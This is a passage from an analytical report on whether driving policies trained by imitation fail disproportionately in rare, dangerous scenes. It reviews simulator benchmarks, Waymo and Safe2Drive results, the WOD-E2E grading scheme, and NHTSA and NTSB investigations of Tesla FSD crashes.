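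Past observations can sometimes supply the missing information, but they create a new risk. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes an expert who knows which of two boxes contains a prize and always opens that one. A model trained on the expert's choices learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because it treats its own choice as if the expert had made it. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. A driving policy makes the same error when it infers from the car's speed that there is no child behind the bus.

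They also simulated a slot machine with five arms, one of which paid out more often than the others. The expert usually pulled the best arm. One model treated its own past pulls as the expert's, and it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs they show. Another model learned only from the payouts and found the best arm in all three.

More recordings don't fix self-delusion, because the expert knew the answer in all of them. Even a data set with every possible sequence of events would have the same bias. Ortega and colleagues say the model needs either assumptions about what is hidden or an expert who gives the right action while the model is acting, as in DAgger. The expert's answers let the model learn what its own actions do and don't reveal. But Mammadov and colleagues' 15% result shows that these answers help little if the expert never demonstrates how to get the missing information.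 The bias is small when the observations nearly reveal the hidden variable.

Swamy (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, reached a similar conclusion for tasks where the hidden information gradually becomes clear. Policies that could act during training used the history to infer this information. Policies trained only on recordings did worse with the history than without it in several control tasks. In an emergency, the hidden information may also become clear too late, because the car is already too close to stop when the child appears.

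*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) adds disturbances that neither the demonstrator nor the policy observes, such as gusts of wind that affect both the motion and the recorded action. It shows how to remove the resulting bias using only recordings, if the disturbance simply adds to the action and its influence ends after a known time. The policy then learns the demonstrator's average action given the history, which in the bus example is still 1% of full braking.

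### What human drivers know

Human drivers, like the policy, can't see through a bus. A careful driver slows down because the bus blocks the view, and the camera records the bus. If enough of the drivers are careful, recordings of human driving can therefore teach a policy to slow down when its view is blocked, which PDM-Lite's recordings can't.

But people have other information that a policy may lack. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, point out that drivers use sounds such as horns and screeching tires, especially in dangerous situations. A driver who hears a siren may stop at a green light, which gives a policy without a microphone an example of stopping at green for no apparent reason. Other sensors can sometimes make up for the missing sound. In Kumor and colleagues' simplified example, a policy with an all-round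 view can infer when a horn would sound and match the driver. Without side cameras, it matches the driver only half the time. Real traffic is rarely so clear-cut, but the inputs in Waymo's 2025 data set include no sound.

Drivers also remember what they can no longer see. A driver who saw a child run behind a bus three seconds ago will brake, but a policy that receives only the current image has no information about the child. Adding past frames would provide that information, but it risks the copycat problem, in which the policy learns to repeat the driver's previous action. Drivers also expect children to be around when the local school lets out. Giving the policy the time and location could make up for some of that missing knowledge.

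Imitating drivers who rely on eye contact or gestures can make a policy too bold. Suppose a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk waves the driver through. If the gesture is too small for the camera to resolve, the recording shows a car driving on in front of someone about to cross. The driver knew it was safe, but the policy learns only that drivers often go when a pedestrian is waiting.

None of these studies measures how much hidden information contributes to the failures of policies trained on human driving. Nguyen and colleagues say it remains open whether their findings apply to human demonstrators. The closest evidence comes from robotics. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, had people guide a robot arm to insert pegs while hiding some information about the task from them, which forced them to explore. Policies that copied these people did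 better on new tasks than policies that copied fully informed ones. In their theory, the error on new tasks scales with

$$\sqrt{I/m}$$

where I measures how much the demonstrator knows about the task and m counts the different tasks in the demonstrations. Halving the information would thus help as much as doubling the number of tasks. Pegs are a long way from traffic, and the human data were limited, but the result suggests that the problem isn't confined to programs that read a simulator's memory. A driving team could try something similar by having people drive in a simulator with only the car's camera images to go by.

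## Failure rates in routine and in dangerous test scenes

Policies trained by imitation fail more often in dangerous test scenes than in routine ones, as we would expect from rare training examples, drift, misleading cues and hidden information. But dangerous scenes are harder for any driver, so the higher failure rate doesn't by itself show that imitation is the cause.

Suppose a policy fails in 1% of routine scenes and 10% of dangerous ones. If a hand-written driving program fails in 0.5% and 5% of the same scenes, dangerous scenes are ten times harder for both, and the policy is simply the worse driver everywhere. If the program fails in 1% and 2%, the policy has a special weakness in dangerous scenes. One way to express this is

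$$C = \frac{f_{\text{policy}}(\text{dangerous})\,/\,f_{\text{policy}}(\text{routine})}{f_{\text{ref}}(\text{dangerous})\,/\,f_{\text{ref}}(\text{routine})}$$

where f is a failure rate and "ref" is a reference driver that didn't learn by imitation. C is 1 in the first case and 5 in the second. A value well above 1 means that the policy's errors are concentrated in dangerous scenes by more than the difficulty of those scenes explains. Calculating C takes four failure rates from the same kind of test, and published studies rarely give all four.

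### Good scores without looking at the road

For years, researchers compared end-to-end driving networks mainly by an open-loop test on nuScenes, which measures how far a planned path is from the recorded one over the next three seconds. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a small network that received only data such as the car's speed and past path, with no camera or other view of the road. Its average error was about 20% lower than that of networks with a full view.

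Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, also removed the past path from the inputs, because a human driver had produced it. Their network, Ego-MLP, received only the car's current motion and a route command. They compared it with UniAD and VAD, two leading camera-based networks of the time, and with a rule that keeps the car going straight at its current speed. The collision and curb columns show how often the planned path ran into another road user or a road edge.

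| Method | Average distance from recorded path | Collisions | Curb contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP (motion only) | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras and motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, without motion data | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| VAD, without motion data | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |

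Ego-MLP stayed closest to the recorded path without any information about the road. This is possible because the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of the nuScenes data, and continuing its current motion is usually right. VAD also relied heavily on the car's motion. When Li and colleagues gave it blank images, it could no longer detect anything, but its planned paths hardly got worse. When they set its speed input to 100 meters per second, the paths became absurd.

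Even in ordinary driving, distance from the recorded path is a poor measure of how well a policy drives. Without motion data, UniAD was about three times as far from that path as Ego-MLP, but it hit the curb less often (see the curb column).

Newer tests score a plan by what would happen if the car followed it. NAVSIM, for example, checks four-second plans for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress. Networks given no view of the road do much worse on this test. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) reports a score of 65.6 out of 100 for one such network and 88.1 for a leading network with cameras and laser sensors.

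*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski et al., 2024) let UniAD and VAD drive in dangerous simulated scenes. The researchers turned 14 nuScenes recordings into 3D models that can produce realistic camera images from wherever the car goes. They placed another vehicle in the car's way, either standing in the lane, crossing from the side, or drifting into the lane from the opposite direction. If the car did nothing, it would crash after about four seconds.

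Both networks failed severely, although they detected the other vehicles accurately. The scenes with a stationary vehicle, at least, don't require exceptional skill, because a car traveling at 15 meters per second has 60 meters in which to stop and needs about 31, including one second of reaction time.

These tests differed from the nuScenes evaluation in two ways: the scenes were dangerous, and the networks were controlling the car for the first time. Some of the failures might have occurred on an empty road too, so the good nuScenes scores don't establish that the networks drive well until there is danger.

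### Waymo's test by difficulty

Lu and colleagues came closer to separating the two effects by testing the same policies in closed loop at several levels of difficulty. They took ten-second scenes from over 100,000 miles of San Francisco recordings and ranked them with the classifier described earlier, which predicts collisions and near-misses for an existing Waymo planner. A policy failed a scene if the car touched anything or left the road at any point. The policies received the positions of lanes and road users from Waymo's perception system, so poor perception is unlikely to explain most failures.

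The team compared four ways of training:

- Behavior cloning, which learns only from the recordings.
- MGAIL, which also imitates the recordings but practices driving in the simulator, so that it learns to end up in the same situations as the demonstrator.
- SAC, which learns by reward alone and never sees a demonstration.
- BC-SAC, their own method, which combines cloning with reward.

BC-SAC looks for the policy that maximizes

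$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The first term is the reward R that the policy collects when it drives in simulation. The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count less. The second term is ordinary cloning, averaged over the recordings D. It grows when the policy π gives a high probability to the action a that the demonstrator took in situation s. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Both terms guide the policy in situations that the recordings cover well, but elsewhere the cloning term provides little guidance and the policy relies mainly on the reward.

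The reward itself is simple, because imitation already teaches most of what good driving looks like:

$$R = \min(d-1,\,0) + \mathrm{clip}(-1-e,\,-2,\,0)$$

Here d is the distance in meters to the nearest vehicle, and e is the distance to the road edge, which is negative while the car is on the road. "Clip" keeps the second part between −2 and 0. A car that passes 40 centimeters from another vehicle loses 0.6, as does one that drives 40 centimeters inside the road edge. A car at least a meter from both loses nothing. Unlike a penalty for collisions alone, this penalty starts before the car hits anything.

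The table shows the percentage of scenes in which each policy failed, averaged over three training runs. The last column shows the distance each policy covered compared with the recorded driver.

| Method and training scenes | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All scenes | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, all | 9.74 | 6.72 | 5.14 | 4.35 | 99% |
| Cloning, hardest 10% | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98% |
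| Cloning, hardest 1% | 7.66 | 7.84 | 6.63 | 6.85 | 94% |
| MGAIL, hardest 10% | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 97% |
| SAC, all | 5.29 | 4.64 | 4.12 | 6.66 | 78% |
| SAC, hardest 10% | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71% |
| BC-SAC, hardest 10% | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 88% |

On the hardest 1% of scenes, BC-SAC failed 2.59% of the time and MGAIL 4.21%, which is the 38% reduction that Lu and colleagues report. BC-SAC's failure rate was also 55% lower than that of plain cloning. BC-SAC covered less distance, and a slower car has fewer chances to hit something. But slowness probably isn't the main reason it failed less often, because a small extra reward for progress made it drive considerably farther without making it much less safe.

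### Concentrated error or plain difficulty

A policy trained by behavior cloning on all scenes failed almost twice as often in the hardest 1% of scenes as in the harder half. Two comparisons suggest that the difficulty of the scenes is only part of the reason.

The first two rows show that training on the hardest 10% of scenes instead of all of them cut cloning's failure rate in the hardest 1% from 9.74% to 5.79%. The method and the test scenes were the same, so a different mix of recordings could have prevented about 40% of the original failures. A few of these failures may instead have disappeared because the selected training scenes come from the same separate batch of recordings as the hard test scenes.

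The other comparison uses SAC as the reference driver. From the harder half to the hardest 1%, SAC's failure rate rose by a factor of 1.3 when trained on all scenes, and cloning's by a factor of 1.9. That gives C ≈ 1.5. For the versions trained on the hardest 10%, C is about 1.8. (The "all scenes" column would exaggerate the effect, because those test scenes come from a different batch.)

However, SAC is a poor reference driver. It swerves and brakes abruptly, and in one of the paper's examples it slows down in an intersection and another vehicle hits it from behind. A policy that often fails in easy scenes will have a low ratio of hard-scene to easy-scene failures even if it handles hard scenes badly. But SAC's failure rate also rises less in absolute terms, by 1.2 percentage points compared with 4.6 for cloning. I take this as moderate evidence that cloning's failures are concentrated in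 dangerous scenes.

Covariate shift seems to explain only part of the problem. MGAIL is trained in the simulator, so it should suffer less from covariate shift than cloning does, and it did fail less often at every level of difficulty. But its failure rate still roughly doubled between the harder half of the test scenes and the hardest 1%.

Cloning trained on the hardest 1% of scenes did badly overall, but on the hardest test scenes it failed less often than cloning trained on everything (7.66% against 9.74% in the table). It had apparently learned something about hard scenes at the expense of the rest. It still did worse there than the policy trained on the hardest 10%, so easier training scenes are useful even when only the hardest scenes matter. Training on only the hardest 1% hurt BC-SAC much less, presumably because it could still learn from the reward what to avoid.

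### How far Waymo's result reaches

In these tests, the other traffic repeats its recorded movements whatever the tested car does. If the tested car drives more slowly than the recorded one, a vehicle behind may hit it where a real driver would brake. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures each for BC-SAC and MGAIL, and found that replayed vehicles had hit the tested car in 15 of BC-SAC's failures and six of MGAIL's. Some of these collisions wouldn't happen on a real road, so the test may understate the benefit of adding a reward. It may also miss collisions with real drivers who react badly to an odd maneuver.

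The difficulty score comes from a different planner, so a scene counts as hard if that planner was likely to get into trouble. A scene that confuses only cloned policies may therefore count as easy, which would make these policies' failures look less concentrated in hard scenes than they are.

The hardest 1% of scenes are mostly not emergencies. With ten-second scenes and an average speed of 20 miles per hour, a car meets one of them about every five and a half miles on average, while drivers in the naturalistic studies had a near-crash once every 2,600 to 18,000 miles. The hardest scenes therefore largely involve demanding situations that happen on nearly every trip, such as double-parked cars and tight merges. The team used difficulty as a stand-in for rarity because they could not directly measure how unusual a scene was.

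Within this range, failures are only modestly concentrated in the hardest scenes. If the hardest 1% of scenes have a failure rate of 9.74% and the average is 4.35%, those scenes account for only about 2% of all failures. This is far from the worst case, in which a policy makes nearly all its dangerous mistakes in a handful of scenes. Concentration may increase sharply for real emergencies, but these data can't show whether it does.

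The paper gives no failure rate for the recorded drivers in the same simulator. They presumably got through almost all of the scenes without a collision, since even at the 100-Car rate, which includes minor bumps, they would crash only about four times in 100,000 miles. People can clearly handle these scenes, but if a driver almost never fails in either kind of scene, the two failure rates are too small to show how much harder one kind is than the other.

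### Safe2Drive

*Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer networks on 100 scenes in the CARLA simulator, without training them further. One network, LEAD, was trained to copy the cautious demonstrator of the same name. The other, SimLingo, uses only cameras and contains a small language model. The scores on Bench2Drive, the benchmark of short routes described earlier, come from the networks' own papers.

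| Scenes | LEAD, driving score | LEAD, routes with a collision | SimLingo, driving score | SimLingo, routes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | 94.70 | – | 85.07 | – |
| 75 with work zones | 39.11 | 36% | 33.29 | 45% |
| 10 with jaywalkers | 40.64 | 70% | 55.76 | 50% |
| 15 with hidden pedestrians or other road users | 43.66 | 60% | 69.71 | 40% |
| All 100 | 39.95 | 43% | 41.00 | 45% |

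Both overall scores fell by more than half. Since three-quarters of the scenes are work zones, the overall figures mostly show that the networks fail when cones and barrels redirect a lane. The evidence about pedestrians is much weaker. The collision rates in the jaywalking scenes, 70% for LEAD and 50% for SimLingo, come from seven and five collisions. SimLingo's score for hidden road users is only 15 points below its Bench2Drive score.

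Sahu and colleagues list 12 of SimLingo's 15 routes with hidden road users as successful and six as containing a collision, so at least three successful routes must have included a collision. This makes the success rates hard to interpret.

The team also propose a stricter measure, on which LEAD scores 11.85 and SimLingo 15.27. These low scores reflect comfort more than safety. The added safety penalties reduce LEAD's score only from 39.95 to 36.88, and a multiplier for smooth driving, 0.321 for LEAD, then lowers it to 11.85.

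One scene shows how much the outcome depends on what happens before the emergency. A child runs across the road on a stormy night, and SimLingo's cameras first show the child 0.65 seconds before the car hits the child at 36 kilometers per hour (22 mph). At that speed, the car travels 6.5 meters in that time and needs about 7 meters to stop on a dry road, even if it brakes instantly. A human driver who took one second to react would have hit the child before touching the brake.

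LEAD had 1.2 seconds to react and hit the child at 21 kilometers per hour, after alternating between braking and accelerating. If it had been traveling at a steady 21 kilometers per hour, braking fully at once would have avoided the collision, though a person would probably still have reacted slightly too late. So LEAD should have braked fully at once, while SimLingo needed to be going more slowly before the child came into view. A careful driver might well have been going more slowly in the dark and heavy rain, but nobody has driven these scenes for comparison.

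Some of the failures are unrelated to rare events. LEAD ran a red light on three routes, all in clear daylight, and SimLingo on six, four of them in clear daylight. Red lights are among the most common things a driving network learns from. Sahu and colleagues interpret the daylight violations as a weakness in understanding signals, since visibility was good. The numbers are small, and each route was driven in only one kind of weather, so the daytime routes may have had more difficult junctions. Either way, these violations lower the score but are not evidence that errors concentrate in emergencies.

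The test on the new scenes could easily have included a rule-based driver such as PDM-Lite, the hand-written program behind LEAD's demonstrator, which scores about 97 on Bench2Drive. If PDM-Lite also scored 90 on the new scenes, the networks' drop to 40 would look like a weakness of the networks. If it scored 50, much of the drop would come from the scenes, although PDM-Lite might have its own trouble with work zones because it plans from the simulator's lane map. This comparison matters because in the NoCrash tests, a rival rule-based system completed as few routes in dense traffic as the cloned policy did.

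Route length could matter as well. Driving scores tend to be lower on longer routes, and the paper doesn't give the length of the new ones.

### Grading plans on Waymo's unusual scenes

For Waymo's data set WOD-E2E, Xu and colleagues collected 4,021 segments of driving on real roads, each 20 seconds long. They selected the segments using the filters and human review that kept about 0.03% of the miles. The segments fall into 11 categories, such as construction, cyclists, debris and vehicles cutting in. One category, Spotlight, consists of especially challenging scenes that the team picked by hand. A person drove in some segments and Waymo's software drove in the others.

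The expert grades used in this open-loop test cover one critical moment in each scene. An existing model proposes up to 64 paths for that moment, and the experts choose three of these paths and grade each, starting from ten points. They deduct two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficiency, and can deduct more when several problems occur together. At least one of the three paths must be acceptable, with a grade of six or higher.

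A policy's plan gets the full grade of a path if it stays within a certain tolerance of it, and less if it doesn't:

$$s = g \times 0.1^{\max(m-1,\,0)}, \qquad m = \max\!\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{along}}}{\tau_{\text{along}}},\, \frac{\Delta_{\text{side}}}{\tau_{\text{side}}}\right)$$

Here g is the grade, Δ is the distance between plan and path, and τ is the tolerance. At 11 meters per second (25 mph) or more, the plan may be up to four meters ahead of or behind the path and one meter to the side after three seconds. After five seconds, the limits are 7.2 and 1.8 meters. All these limits shrink at lower speeds. A plan at twice the tolerance gets a tenth of the grade. The evaluation takes the best result among the three paths, averages over the two times, and raises any score below four to four. The overall score is the average of the 11 category scores.

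Three features make this score a weak test of emergencies.

The tolerance is the same in both directions. In the example of the broken-down truck, the human driver stops 1.5 meters behind it. If the experts give that path a ten, a policy that plans to stop two meters farther on also gets a ten because it is within the tolerance, even though it would hit the truck.

Because even a hopeless plan scores four, the average score can hide severe failures. An average of 8.1 could mean that every plan was fairly good, or that 82% of the plans scored nine and the other 18% were hopeless.

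The choice of the critical moment may also reveal part of the correct response to the policy. Xu and colleagues told the experts to pick the earliest frame in which the event is visible and the car has already begun to respond, such as by braking. The policy's inputs include the car's recent path and acceleration, so a policy that just continues the car's motion has a hint that it should slow down. On the road, it would have to start braking without that hint.

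### The latest scores and the recorded drivers

A major advantage of WOD-E2E over Safe2Drive is that it allows the recorded driving to be scored on the same scenes. Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025), in *Poutine*, calculated this score for the validation set, the part whose grades are public. Their own system ranked first in Waymo's 2025 competition. Its first version, Poutine-Base, learned by imitation from 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's unusual scenes, along with machine-written explanations of the driving. A second training stage used the experts' grades as a reward.

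Several systems have since scored higher on the test set, whose grades Waymo keeps secret, and the table below includes three of them. The model in *DriveMA* (2026) describes its intended maneuver in words before planning a path. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, used NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, which writes out its reasoning before planning a path, and adjusted how strongly that text influences the path. The network in *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) closely examines the parts of the image that each candidate path would cross.

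| Driver | Validation scenes | Test scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | 8.13 | – |
| Poutine-Base | 8.12 | 7.91 |
| Poutine, after training by reward | – | 7.99 |
| DriveMA, larger version | – | 8.08 |
| GGDriver | – | 8.11 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, adjusted | 8.30 (358 scenes) | 8.14 |

GGDriver doesn't count as pure imitation in the narrower sense used here, although Sun and colleagues class it that way. One part of it used the experts' grades to learn how to choose among candidate paths, and demonstrations don't contain those grades. Poutine-Base is the better example of imitation, and it did almost as well as the recorded driving.

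I don't think this result refutes the idea that imitators do especially badly in rare scenes, although it appears to. The recorded drives lost almost two points, though few if any of them can have ended in a crash, so much of the difference between 8 and 10 must come from taste or from happening to match a graded path. A version of Poutine trained only on the ordinary Japanese driving, without Waymo's data or any traffic on the right, still scored 7.74. Either ordinary driving is excellent preparation for unusual scenes, or many of these scenes don't require unusual plans. The same language model scored 5.59 without any driving training, so the test does distinguish bad driving from decent driving, but near the top of the scale it probably can't show which decent policies are also safe.

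Which scenes are hard also depends on the test. GGDriver scored 8.77 in construction scenes and 7.85 in scenes with cyclists, while both networks in Safe2Drive scored lowest in work zones. Waymo's training set includes construction scenes chosen by the same filters as the test scenes, which may have helped GGDriver. But one test grades plans and the other lets the car drive, so the comparison shows only that work zones don't have a fixed level of difficulty.

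WOD-E2E has no routine scenes, so it can't be used to tell directly whether failures are concentrated in dangerous ones. The closest available comparison is between its hand-picked Spotlight scenes and the whole set. The smaller version of *DriveMA* scored 7.25 on Spotlight and 8.06 overall, and other systems dropped by similar or larger amounts. Rowe and colleagues report the score of the recorded driving only as an average over all categories. If that score also drops by 0.8 on Spotlight, those scenes are just harder to score well in, but if it stays near 8.1, the systems have a weakness there that the recorded drivers don't share.

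## Crashes of end-to-end systems on public roads

Crashes on public roads are harder to investigate than failures in a simulator because researchers cannot rerun the scene with one thing changed, and usually only the manufacturer has the full recordings. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is the best-documented case, because millions of cars can run it and US regulators have been investigating it for years. The version sold to car owners is a Level 2 system, which means it steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible.

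Tesla discloses only part of how it trains FSD. Recorded human driving presumably plays a large role, but outsiders don't know how much of the training uses rewards or simulation, or what other software checks the network's output. For any given crash, they can usually say only whether a failure of imitation would fit the facts and which other explanations would.

### What "engaged" means in a crash report

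Most of the public data come from the Standing General Order, a rule under which carmakers must report certain crashes to the safety agency NHTSA if a Level 2 system was on within the last 30 seconds before impact. If Tesla's data confirm that it was, the report lists the system as "Verified Engaged". UA.News' *Tesla confirms assistance system before fatal New Jersey crash* points out that this entry doesn't show that the system was in control, because the driver may have taken over. A driver who takes over at 65 miles per hour and brakes moderately, at three meters per second squared, stops in about ten seconds, well within the 30-second window.

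A crash in Katy, Texas, shows how easily one can blame the wrong driver, whether human or software. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 went straight at a junction where the street ends and drivers have to turn right. It drove into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told the authorities that an automated driving system was engaged, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026). On that account, the crash could have been mistaken for a typical failure of a policy trained by imitation.

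The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, then published the car's data. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirms that the driver had engaged FSD but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going faster than 70 miles per hour in a 30 mph zone. Prosecutors had already charged him with manslaughter on July 1, according to Covering Katy, a local news site. The NTSB's findings are preliminary and don't yet give a probable cause, so they don't rule out that the software contributed before the override. But they make it very unlikely that a driving policy made the car accelerate toward the house.

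The NTSB had faced a similar problem five years earlier, after a fatal Tesla crash near Spring, Texas. It tested a similar car at the site and found that Autosteer, the steering part of Tesla's older Autopilot system, wasn't available on that stretch of road (NTSB, 2021).

### Glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's longest-running FSD investigation began in October 2024 with four crashes in poor visibility. When the first stage ended on March 18, 2026, it covered nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, common conditions such as sun glare or airborne dust impaired the cameras, and the system either didn't detect the problem or warned the driver only just before impact. In the additional crashes found in Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

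NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall, and widened it to about 3.2 million vehicles. Tesla had started work on a better visibility detector in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. AP (2026) reported this as the much stronger claim that the update would have prevented those three crashes. NHTSA also has doubts about the updated detector and is looking at six more recent incidents.

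The alleged defect is a failure to warn the driver, which probably has little to do with imitation. In a July 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asks for the detector's decision threshold and its numbers of false alarms and misses. The detector therefore appears to be a classifier, with the usual trade-off between the two errors. NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

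The simplest explanation for why the car kept driving toward something its cameras couldn't make out is its sensors. Tesla relies on cameras alone, while other companies building self-driving cars add radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. One internal document that Tesla gave NHTSA is titled "Radar Saves Us".

A careful driver who is blinded by the sun slows down, and a policy could learn to do the same. Imitation might make this harder if the demonstrators' eyes cope with glare better than the cameras do. The recordings would then pair washed-out images with a driver who continues at full speed because the driver can still see that the road is clear. This would be another case of the hidden-information problem, in which the demonstrator acts on information that the policy lacks. Rarity may matter too. NHTSA calls glare, fog and dust "relatively common", but their combination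 with a slow or stopped vehicle just ahead would be rare in the data.

The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023, before Tesla switched to a single driving network in 2024, which is a more basic reason not to count it as evidence about end-to-end driving. The documents don't give the software version for any of the nine crashes.

NHTSA has asked for much of what is missing, including the crash videos, the software versions and the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust. The request for training examples covers only the visibility detector, so the answer wouldn't show what data the driving policy was trained on. Tesla's reply was due on August 12, 2026, but the public may never see much of it. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* counted 55 documents on the investigation's web page, nearly all of them fully redacted or requests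 for redaction. There seems to have been no recall as of late 2026.

### Red lights and the wrong side of the road

The other large investigation concerns violations of ordinary traffic rules. NHTSA opened it in October 2025 with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). In six of the crashes, a car with FSD engaged entered an intersection against a red light and collided with another vehicle. Other reports describe cars that crossed a double yellow line, turned into oncoming lanes or went straight from a turn-only lane.

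Red lights are among the most common situations in driving, so a lack of examples can't be the main explanation. Some of the cars had stopped properly at the red light and then started moving while it was still red. This is the opposite of the inertia problem, in which a stopped car stays put after the light changes, but causal confusion could produce it. In recordings, the driver's start usually coincides with other events, such as cars in the next lane moving off or cross traffic stopping. A policy that relied on one of these cues would be right at most lights but wrong where, for example, the next lane has its own green arrow.

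It is at least as plausible that the cars misread the light. Some owners complained that the car's screen displayed the wrong signal, which suggests a problem with perception. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, so something about its layout may have confused the system. Tesla has since taken action there, but NHTSA's document doesn't explain what Tesla changed. A corrected map, new training data and a hand-written exception would each point to a different cause.

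The lane errors are harder to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues' simulated car steered toward its next route point regardless of the traffic in between. A car that turns from a through lane might be doing something similar, or it might have misread the markings. Distinguishing the two would require the video, the system's planned path, and its record of the lanes and signals.

Nobody outside Tesla could say how often this happens, because the 58 incidents come from complaints, crash reports and news stories, and there is no count of the red lights at which FSD behaved correctly. NHTSA issued *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) in December 2025, and the case doesn't appear to have moved to an engineering analysis or a recall since.

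In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition about Tesla's robotaxis speeding in school zones, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers Tesla robotaxi school-zone speeding petition*. Imitation could explain the speeding, since people speed in school zones and a policy that copied them would too. However, the petition rests on a few videos, and NHTSA hasn't decided whether to investigate.

### Stationary on the freeway

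*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in October 2025 in which Tesla drivers died after their cars stopped in a freeway lane. On October 6, at about 9:25 p.m., a truck clipped a 2020 Model 3 stopped in the center lane of Interstate 4 in Florida and pushed it into another truck. On October 31, shortly after 3 a.m., a pickup rear-ended another 2020 Model 3 in Mesa, Arizona.

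The news site Electrek revealed the connection with driver assistance ten months later by matching the crashes to Tesla's redacted filings. According to *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026), the filing for the Mesa crash lists the system as "Verified Engaged" and the car as "Stopped" at 0 mph, in clear weather.

These crashes look like the inertia problem, which could explain why a car stayed stopped but not why it stopped in the first place. The system may have braked for something that wasn't there, which drivers call phantom braking. It may have stopped the car after getting no response from a driver who had fallen asleep or become ill, although stopping in a live lane is itself dangerous. Or the driver may have braked by hand within the 30-second window.

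Public records don't show which system was on, because Tesla redacted the description of each crash and the software version, and "engaged" can mean either FSD or Autopilot. If it was Autopilot, the crash may have nothing to do with an end-to-end network. Tesla said in its filing for Mesa that it holds data from the car's event recorder, which could show when the car braked and whether anyone was pressing the pedal. Knowing how long the car had been standing there would also help, because a stop of several minutes would be hard to blame on a driver who had just taken over.

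### Crashes reported since the summer of 2026

Further reports have the same gaps. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, in which driver assistance was engaged, according to Tesla's data. In August, a Model Y crossed the median of a highway in Vineland, New Jersey, and killed an oncoming driver. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added three cases in November. Running a stop sign could be a failure of perception or of the policy, and leaving the road could be drift, but drivers who have taken over also do these things.

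The crash that most resembles the rare scenes in this report happened on October 13 in Fairfield, California. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that a Tesla drove through cones and flares that closed off a freeway at night and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver said he was asleep with FSD on. Closed freeways are rare in recordings of ordinary driving, and both networks in the Safe2Drive simulator tests did badly where cones redirected traffic. If the driver's account is right, a good explanation would be that the policy kept following its lane. But investigators haven't confirmed that FSD was on, and the police haven't released the car's model or software version.

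### The companies' own figures

Individual crashes can't show whether a system is safer than human drivers, so the companies publish crash rates. In late 2025, Tesla reported on its safety page about five million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with about 700,000 for the average US driver. Over 56.7 million miles, Waymo's driverless taxis had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers, according to a 2025 paper by Kusano and colleagues at the company.

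The trouble with Tesla's figure is that it measures the software and a human supervisor together. If the policy makes m dangerous mistakes per mile and the supervisor catches a share c of them, the crash rate is

$$r = m\,(1-c)$$

Two supervised policies can have the same published crash rate even if one makes dangerous mistakes 100 times as often as the other. A policy that makes a dangerous mistake every 500,000 miles, with a supervisor who catches 90% of them, would crash once in five million miles. So would a policy that makes one every 5,000 miles with a supervisor who catches 99.9%.

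The comparison with the average driver has other weaknesses:

- Owners choose when to use FSD. If they turn it off in heavy rain or near a confusing junction, the hardest miles count as human driving.
- The average US car is older than the average Tesla and less likely to have automatic emergency braking, and the national figures include drunk drivers.
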